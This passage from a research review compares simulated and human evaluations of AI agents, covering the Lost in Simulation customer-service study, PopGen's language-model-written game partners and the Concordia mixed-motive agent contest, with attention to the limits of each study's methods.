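Simulated and human success rates can also be similar on average but differ on individual tasks. *Lost in Simulation* used 18 tau-bench tasks at six levels of difficulty, from tasks a GPT-4o agent never completed in five simulated runs to tasks it always completed. Across the levels, the agent's simulated success rate was 50 percent by design, and its success rate with participants in the United States was 45.2 percent. But with those participants, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on the tasks it had never completed in simulation, and only 39.0 percent of the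 time on those it had completed in 60 percent of simulated runs.

How the researchers chose the tasks explains part of the first difference. An agent with a true success rate of 20 percent on a task has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably just hard. The selection method cannot easily explain the drop from 60 to 39 percent, although each level contained only three tasks.

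The simulated customer also hid differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was wider among participants aged 55 and over, with rates of 52.1 and 33.4 percent. Among younger adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success rates were between 43 and 47 percent.

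The researchers then read 45 failed conversations of each kind to find out who was at fault. The agent alone was at fault in 22 of the simulated conversations and 11 of the human ones, and the customer alone in 18 of the simulated conversations and 28 of the human ones. A designer who relied on the simulation would therefore spend too much effort on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping it cope with vague or mistaken customers. But the human participants were also playing a role, and some of their errors may have come from misreading their instructions, which real customers don't have.

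### Partner programs from PopGen

Calling a language model for every move of a game is slow and expensive. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu et al., 2026) instead uses one to write each partner as a program. The model first lists many styles of play, such as a cook who specializes in putting onions in the pot, and keeps the best candidates. For each style, it writes code that chooses the partner's moves. A second model checks whether the program's play shows the intended style. If it doesn't, an adviser model suggests corrections, and the process repeats until the program passes or the attempts run out.

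These partners come with a readable description, unlike the self-play populations in earlier Overcooked studies. The description is not always accurate. The Overcooked programs showed the intended style in only 63 percent of the games that the judging model evaluated, and partners that the team trained with rewards written by a language model did so in 41 percent.

Teiletche and colleagues used the programs as training partners in four games, including Overcooked and a chase in which two hunters can catch rabbits alone or stags together. The resulting agent had the highest average score with new partners in every game, but in two games, including Overcooked, its lead over the best alternative was within the variation between training runs. In Overcooked, its average score with its worst partner was 31 points, compared with 11 for the best alternative, but the standard deviation between runs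 was 45. Agents trained with only one or two different partners all failed completely with at least one new partner. Average scores rose as training partners were added, but the gains leveled off after four.

No people took part in the study. The researchers wrote the new partners by hand as scripts, each with a distinct style of play. These scripts are independent of PopGen's language model, but they are the same kind of partner as its programs, and that similarity may favor agents that trained with those programs. A language model also rated how realistic each style was, so the study does not show that people play in these ways. The programs could still be useful test partners, because a tester who finds a failure can read the code and then look for the same habit in recordings of people.

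### Mixed motives in the Concordia contest

The Concordia contest tests agents in scenes where players benefit from cooperating but their interests partly conflict. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five text-based settings. Friends choose a pub, merchants haggle over prices, workers decide whether to strike, villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show play games such as the stag hunt. A language model narrates and determines what happens after each move.

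The organizers wrote partners with recognizable habits, such as naive altruists, stubborn players and people who cooperate only if others do. They tested each agent with these partners in two modes. In visitor mode, the agent controls a minority of players, who have to fit in with the partners around them. In resident mode, copies of the agent form the majority, so much of the test is self-play, but the few outsiders can show whether the agent still cooperates with someone who behaves differently.

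Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all built on the same small language model, Gemma 2. The average score was 0.43, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scene and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline that tried to act rationally. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenes that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behavior. Several teams reported much higher scores in the practice scenes than in the final ones, which suggests they had adapted their agents to the practice partners.

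Some of these failures may come from Gemma 2 rather than poor cooperation, since it sometimes produced text unrelated to the scene. The scores also do not show how well the best possible agent would have done with each partner, so part of the shortfall with stubborn players may have been unavoidable.

The contest's 197 human participants designed agents but did not play in the scenes. All the partners were language models, which may be easier to get along with than people, judging by the customer-service results. Because every scene runs in text, a person could take over one partner's role and leave everything else unchanged. Repeating the persuasion scenes this way would show whether the agents that failed to persuade a simulated villager also fail when a person plays the villager.
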